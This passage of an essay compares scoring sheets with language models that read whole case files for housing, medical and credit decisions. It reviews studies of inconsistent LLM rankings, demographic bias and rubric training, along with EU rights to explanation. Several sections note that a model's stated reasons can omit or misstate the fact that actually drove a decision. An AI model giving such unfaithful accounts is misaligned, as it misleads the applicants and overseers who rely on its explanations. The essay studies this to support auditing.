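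However, this inference has a serious gap, because a rubric adds up features of an answer, not features of an applicant. "Concludes from the dates that the stay is no excuse" is a single checklist item, but a model can meet it only by reading two facts together, so a weighted sum of such criteria could reward what the caseworker does. None of these studies measured whether training changed how facts about a person interact in the model's decisions, as the two-by-two test would. Rubric training with separately added criteria seems to teach some models to include more material, sometimes at the expense of the main point. We don't yet know whether it also teaches them to give fixed weights to an applicant's circumstances.

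Defenders of rubrics think they should be written better. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) recommend that each criterion test the smallest meaningful unit, which may be larger than a single fact, and that criteria reflect what the user needs. Suppose someone asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, which this person doesn't need. To check the judge, an author can apply the logic of the matched-pair test, editing an answer so that the correct verdict on a criterion changes and confirming that the judge's verdict changes too.

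With rubrics written this way, a small model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on new prompts. It also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside benchmarks, but those use rubrics too, so the gains don't rule out the problem that the medical studies found. Training on simulated business tasks provides somewhat better evidence, because it raised scores on three separate tool-use benchmarks by 4.5 to 7.4 points. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in showing that expert rubrics are valuable.

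They also see partial credit as an advantage, because an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores higher than one that meets 15, and the model can learn from the difference. This works well when the criteria matter about equally, but badly if one of the two unmet criteria was to notice that the hospital stay came too late.

### A direct experiment

Researchers could test how training affects decisions about people by training three copies of one base model on the same housing files. They would choose files on which the scoring sheet and a panel of careful caseworkers reach the same verdict, so that the verdicts fit either way of deciding. The verdicts would be the same for all three copies, and only the explanations would differ, as in this example of an applicant who has a child and missed appointments for no known reason.

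| Copy | What it learns to write |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Refuse. |
| Features | Child, 2 points; missed appointments, −3 points. The total is −1, so refuse. |
| Cases | An earlier applicant also missed appointments for no known reason, and the office refused. Another missed them because the office had cancelled them, and it made the grant. This applicant is like the first, so refuse. |

The two kinds of explanation should be about equally long and confident, because Brazilek and Dunn's results suggest that tone alone can have an effect. Researchers should also train each copy several times from different random starting points, since two runs could differ by chance.

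They would then test the copies on new files where the scoring sheet gives a different result from the caseworkers, such as one in which a hospital stay explains the absences. The tests should include close variants in which the stay began too late to explain the absences or the added detail is irrelevant, so that a copy can't do well by accepting every excuse. A copy that writes out points before deciding will tend to decide by points, so the researchers should also ask every copy for a score alone, without written points. Testing the copies on job applications or kidney patients would show whether the effect carries over to decisions the training never covered.

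If the copy trained on cases excused only the valid absences and the copy trained on features excused none, the form of the explanation would have changed how the model decides. The verdict-only copy would show how the model tends to decide when trained without explanations. If all three made the same decisions, the base model's earlier training would probably matter more than the form of the explanation.

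Training two more copies of the model could test the suspicion about rubrics. Both would train on the same files and criteria, but the judge would score the criteria separately for one copy and together for the other. If the interaction between missed appointments and a hospital stay weakened only in the copy trained on separate scores, that would be direct evidence that adding up criteria teaches a model to add up facts about people.

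## How each way of deciding fails when the stakes are high

Suppose a scoring sheet and a language model that reads whole files each wrongly refuse 50 of 1,000 applicants for housing grants. The two groups probably differ. The applicants the sheet wrongly refuses are likely to have something in common, such as an excuse the sheet has no box for, and a second run would refuse the same 50. The model's 50 may be more mixed, and on a second run it might give some of them grants and refuse people it had approved. An office choosing between the two needs to know whom each would wrongly refuse, how often, whether anyone would notice, and whether those people could contest the decision.

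### Errors built into a list

A list fails people whose circumstances it doesn't cover. *Representation Fidelity* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) describes the form Germany uses to decide who gets a care allowance. The form uses a four-point scale to rate independence in activities such as washing and moving around. It works badly for conditions that come and go, because someone who can wash on Monday but can't get out of bed on Thursday has no accurate answer to give.

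A listed feature can also be a poor substitute for what the office wants to know. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* discusses a well-known case in which a health algorithm used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

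Scoring people with fixed points also favors those who know what to say. The VI-SPDAT, the housing questionnaire, relies on what applicants report about themselves. An applicant whose friend has been through the interview may know which troubles to mention, and so may score higher than someone who has the same troubles but is ashamed of them.

So many communities have used that questionnaire that one badly chosen question could affect a great many people. But uniform errors are easier to find and correct. Because Los Angeles had comparable scores for everyone, it could see that white clients tended to score higher, and a correction to a form applies to every later applicant.

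### Errors in reading a case

Someone who reads a full account can consider the care applicant's bad Thursdays, but only if the account mentions them. Deciding this way therefore favours people who write well or have an advocate. It also allows irrelevant sympathy and prejudice to affect the decision, and these may have influenced the federal judges in the war crimes appeal. When a language model reads the account, its decision can also vary from run to run.

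These errors are hard to audit because no single entry or weight is wrong. A refusal letter may give a plausible reason that had little to do with the decision. The applicant would then appeal against that reason instead of the real one.

| | Scoring sheet | Model reading whole files |
|---|---|---|
| Who is wronged | People whose circumstances have no box or whom a proxy misrepresents | People who write badly, attract little sympathy or get an unlucky run |
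| How often | Whenever the same circumstances recur | At a rate that depends on the model, the wording and the run |
| Who might notice | An auditor who compares groups | Someone who edits files and reruns them |
| What the person can contest | A wrong entry or an unfair weight, but less easily a missing box | The stated reason, which may not be the real one |

A language model that reads answers to a fixed questionnaire can fail in both ways, because it receives only the facts the questionnaire asks for and may still judge those inconsistently.

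### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues tested such a procedure in *Street-Level AI*, using real assessments of people who sought homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. To keep the data confidential, they used two models small enough to run on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. A model read the questionnaire answers of two households and chose one for transitional housing. The researchers repeated this for about 40% of all possible pairs, combined the choices into a ranking, and then ran the whole procedure again.

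The table shows the correlation between each model's two rankings.

| Group | Households | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | .25 | .48 |
| Families | 698 | .13 | .28 |
| Young people | 561 | .20 | .03 |

With correlations this low, a household near the top of one list could easily be near the bottom of the next. The answers that best predicted a ranking also changed between runs, and some counted in a household's favour on one run and against it on the other. Unanswered questions were often among the most influential.

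The models' rankings had almost no relation to the VI-SPDAT scores, with correlations between −.20 and .22. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the prompt asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing, and a model could reasonably choose the one likely to benefit more, even if it was less vulnerable. But a different priority can't explain why the same model gave inconsistent answers.

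Pokharel and colleagues also checwhether the rankings predicted which households caseworkers gave intensive housing help. Their measure is the chance that a household that received help ranks above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, Llama about 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, every ranking, including the official ones, scored between 0.51 and 0.57, only slightly better than guessing. Caseworkers could offer only the housing that was available, so even an excellent judge of need would have scored well below 1.

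A separate test used ten pairs of household profiles that were already public, so it could include larger models such as GPT-4. When eight models saw only the household data, repeated runs on the same pair mostly agreed, but the models favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the less vulnerable one in others. When given only a low, medium or high estimate of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, each model followed a consistent priority. Seven favoured the lower-risk household, and GPT-3.5 favoured the higher-risk one. When the models saw both the data and the estimates, most moved towards the priority they had shown with the estimates alone. Asking them to predict the risk before choosing made little difference.

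One explicit feature made the models more consistent, but it didn't necessarily make them follow policy more closely. American homelessness services are supposed to put the most vulnerable people first, and seven of the eight models did the opposite. An office that supplies risk scores also has to explain what they are for. All the models are now old. The very low correlations apply only to the two small models, because the larger ones never did the full ranking.

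### Changing only the patient's social description

In medicine, researchers have tested for prejudice by keeping the clinical facts the same and changing who the patient is. Omar, Soffer and colleagues ran a large test of this kind, announced in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different social descriptions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

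According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, language models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

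Some social facts can matter to a doctor. For example, it may be unsafe to discharge a homeless patient who needs to rest indoors. But that doesn't justify giving a scan to a rich patient and not to a poor patient with the same symptoms. Patients also couldn't easily discover the difference, because they don't see the recommendation they would have received if they had been described differently.

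Later tests suggest that the problem persists but varies with the medical question. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the method on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Bias in LLMs' Clinical Decision-Making for Dizziness*, gave twelve models 100 cases of dizziness and found that mental health referral rates fell for some groups, including by 7.7 percentage points for homeless patients and 12.2 points for Black transgender women. In the *Nature Medicine* study, descriptions of this kind had made such referrals more likely, so a hospital couldn't correct the bias with a fixed adjustment for each group.

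Tessler and colleagues also found smaller gaps when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. A model seems to rely more on social cues when the medical evidence is ambiguous, which supports recording the important clinical features explicitly. But hospitals are also most likely to want advice about ambiguous cases.

More recent models still change their answers when demographic details are added to the prompt. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested three models on dental X-rays, with 7,050 comparisons for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its diagnosis in 14.1% of comparisons, GPT-5.4 in 7.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 3.2%. GPT-5.4 changed its treatment plan most often, at 9.0%.

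### Prejudice or sensitivity to wording

It is hard to tell how much a patient's gender affects a model's answers without knowing how often harmless rewording also changes them. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested both with DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

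Some audits, such as *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), turn off the model's random choice of words. This removes variation between runs but not sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues re-examined an earlier study of medical advice and found effects larger than the variation between runs in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not clearly larger than that of paraphrases that changed a similar share of the text.

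The comparison can still detect bias. In a test with short biographies of professors and nurses, changing a man's biography to a woman's made Qwen3-32B less inclined to identify the person as a professor. The shift was small and rarely changed the answer, but its direction was consistent.

If a model is merely sensitive to wording, some patients should gain and others lose, and much of this should cancel out over many cases. The consistent gap between rich and poor patients in the *Nature Medicine* results is harder to explain that way. The dental figures are weaker evidence of prejudice because they count changes in any direction.

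A patient who is denied a scan because the case was worded differently is hardly better off than one who is denied it because of a social label. Arbitrary errors are spread over more people, and an audit that only compares group averages could miss them completely. A hospital should measure both how often answers change and whether the changes favour some patients over others.

### Five models and the same ethics cases

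An applicant's result can also depend on which model the office bought. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 medical dilemmas and asked five models whether to approve the action proposed in each. Each model answered every case three times.

| Model | Said yes | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
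| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 85% of cases |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 100% |

Only Llama-3-8B, by far the smallest of the five models, had a clearly different approval rate from the others. But models with the same approval rate can approve different cases. On average, two models gave the same answer 79% of the time, and the answers were not unanimous in 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. Excluding Llama, the answers still differed in 14 of those cases.

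These models were much more consistent than the ones that ranked households in St. Louis. The researchers set randomness as low as the settings allowed, and half of the cases were 18 words or fewer, so there was little for a model to overlook. A messier case file might produce more variation. Consistency also doesn't help a patient whose hospital uses the dissenting model, because a second run will usually give the same answer.

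Models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' reasons in seven cases where every model had said no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially. A hospital that wanted to use such a refusal as a precedent would have to choose one of the reasons. The study can't show which model wrongs more patients, because the researchers did not decide which answers were right and no clinical ethicist helped write the cases.

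### Comparing the record with the person's own account

Running the model again or using a second model will not reveal a fact that is missing from the record. Elstner and Potthast propose looking for such facts by comparing the record with a description written by the person the record is about. They call the quality of the match "representation fidelity". The description is used to check the record, not to make the decision.

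A description mismatches the record when it adds something, omits something or contradicts the record. The score counts only additions, which include new subjects, new details and more specific versions of recorded facts. Despite the name, a higher score means a worse match.

In the researchers' example, a bank's record of a loan applicant shows an overdrawn account and less than a year in the current job. The applicant's letter explains that fees for a language course left the account overdrawn by 175 marks, and that the job is a probationary civil-service post. Both facts make the record look less alarming. After counting all the additions in the letter, the researchers gave the record a score of 25.

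The letter is fictional, however. Elstner and Potthast started with 1,000 records from a German credit dataset and had six language models write 30,000 letters to match them. Experts annotated 47 of the letters and found an average of almost 24 additions per letter. The study demonstrates the method but can't show how much real banks overlook, because the models invented the extra facts.

Counting additions is also a poor way to find decisive ones. A housing applicant who writes only "the letters went to my old address" adds one fact, while another might fill a page with stories about pets and childhood. The second record would get a much worse score, although only the first applicant has a good excuse. The score could therefore favour people who write at length, a familiar problem with case reading. Elstner and Potthast suggest that experts could weight additions by relevance, but leave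 that for future work. Automatic scoring isn't ready either, since their best method correlated with the experts' counts at only about .48.

### Telling people how well the features fit them

A companion paper, *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026), applies the same idea to designing the list of features. People report what they think is relevant to a decision about them. The designers measure how much these reports differ, then keep the features that enough people mention. They choose the cut-off by weighing the accuracy of the resulting decisions against how well the list covers each person. Before using the list, they publish what it leaves out and which groups it covers worst. Each new applicant then learns how well the list fits them, and a human reviews the worst-fitting cases.

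The fit in their results is a simple share:

Coverage = reported facts that are on the list / all the facts the person reported

For one invented applicant, the list included 20 of 29 reported facts, so coverage was 69%. (The paper's formal definition also penalises features on the list that the person did not report, but its figures follow the simpler formula.)

Elstner and Potthast tried this on 400 invented people, cutting a list of 570 possible features to the 236 that at least 2% of people mentioned. Average coverage was 93.5% for the largest group but 70.8% for the smallest, which made up about 5% of the population. A rule that drops rare features will usually cover small groups less well, because the facts that matter especially to them are rare in the population as a whole. Publishing the gap would at least let people know about it.

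Coverage has the same weakness as counting additions when it is used to flag individual cases. Suppose a housing applicant reports twenty facts and the list includes all except the misdirected letters. Coverage is 95%, which the researchers would class as "well represented", so nobody would review the file. The office could instead flag everyone who reports a fact that the designers have never seen, but 79 of the 100 new applicants in the simulation did so, and sending that many to a caseworker would save little work. Coverage seems more useful for finding groups that a form serves badly than for finding the person with the decisive exception.

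### What European law requires

European law gives people some right to a human review and an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

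The word "solely" leaves a gap, since an office could have a caseworker sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a prohibited decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court ruled on the separate right to information about the logic of an automated decision. An organisation must explain how it used the person's data in a way the person can understand, and a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. An office can find this out by editing a file and running the model again.

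Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. When an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision about someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those used for public benefits, credit, hiring and emergency triage. Article 86 does not itself give anyone a right to a new decision.

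The Act's duties for these high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a refused applicant might argue that it already applies. The office could reply that the rules defining a high-risk system do not apply yet. Until December 2027, the GDPR is the safer basis for a complaint.

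Both laws mainly help people who already suspect that something is wrong. An applicant whose refusal letter correctly cites "missed appointments" may never learn that the file also contained an unread note about the old address.

### Rules for ordinary cases and a full reading for exceptions

One compromise is to decide ordinary applications by stated features and read the unusual ones in full. Human caseworkers may already work roughly this way. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2024) studied the services that households in St. Louis received between 2007 and 2014, before the city adopted vulnerability scores. Decision trees of no more than four levels matched the caseworkers' choice for 9,481 of 12,546 households. The researchers treated the other 3,065 as possible uses of discretion.

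These departures followed a pattern. A more complex model that used the same kind of recorded information predicted the two main services very well, scoring about 0.94 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Much of what looks like discretion may therefore be a consistent response to combinations of listed facts. An office could account for those combinations by adding interactions to its formula, without anyone reading the full file.

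The departures also seem to have done some good. For 688 households, the short rules predicted emergency shelter but the caseworker assigned transitional housing, which is more intensive. These households were estimated to benefit more than a random selection of households predicted to get shelter would have. The 749 households moved in the other direction did not lose significantly more than a random selection would have. Both findings rely on a statistical model's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

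The study also shows that the rules for ordinary cases can be unfair. One inferred rule assigned transitional housing to men with very low incomes who were under 23 or had called the hotline before, while women had to be under 19. If an office adopted such a rule, reviewing exceptions carefully would not make it fair, because most women's cases would never reach that review. The office would need to audit the rule for ordinary cases separately.

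### Who finds the exceptions

A mixed procedure depends on someone recognising which cases are exceptions. Applicants know their circumstances best, but many won't know which facts matter or that they can ask for a review. Software that uses only the listed features can flag unusual combinations of them, but not a fact that nobody recorded. A language model can search the whole file for possible excuses, but the clinical and moral tests show that it may miss the decisive fact or mention it without using it.

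Suppose an office applies its rules and refuses 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a valid excuse that the form does not record. A model flags 60 of those 100 for review, along with 90 of the other 900. Caseworkers read 150 files instead of 1,000 and, if they judge them well, correct 60 mistakes. But 40 people are still wrongly refused, and nothing in the office's records shows that those refusals were mistakes.

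The office can estimate how many valid excuses went unflagged by having caseworkers read a random sample of the 850 unflagged files. In a sample of 100, they should find about five, because 40 of the 850 files (4.7%) contain a valid excuse. They can then look for what those files have in common and change the flagging instructions or add a box to the form. When the grant could prevent someone from losing their home, the office might reasonably accept many more false alarms to miss fewer valid excuses.

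The model's stated reasons shouldn't determine which files get a full reading, since they can omit the fact that changed the decision. It would be better to have the model list possible exceptions and quote the passages that support them. A caseworker can then check a quoted discharge date, for example, against the original letter. This catches invented excuses, but only the random sample would reveal those the model left out.

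The reviewer also has to be free to disagree with the model. *Discretionary Trees* describes an earlier study of child welfare workers who used a risk-scoring tool. The workers often used their own knowledge of a family to make up for the tool's limits, but organisational pressure sometimes led them to follow its recommendation against their better judgement. A housing office could reduce that pressure by having caseworkers record a decision before they see the model's, and by not penalising them for disagreeing.
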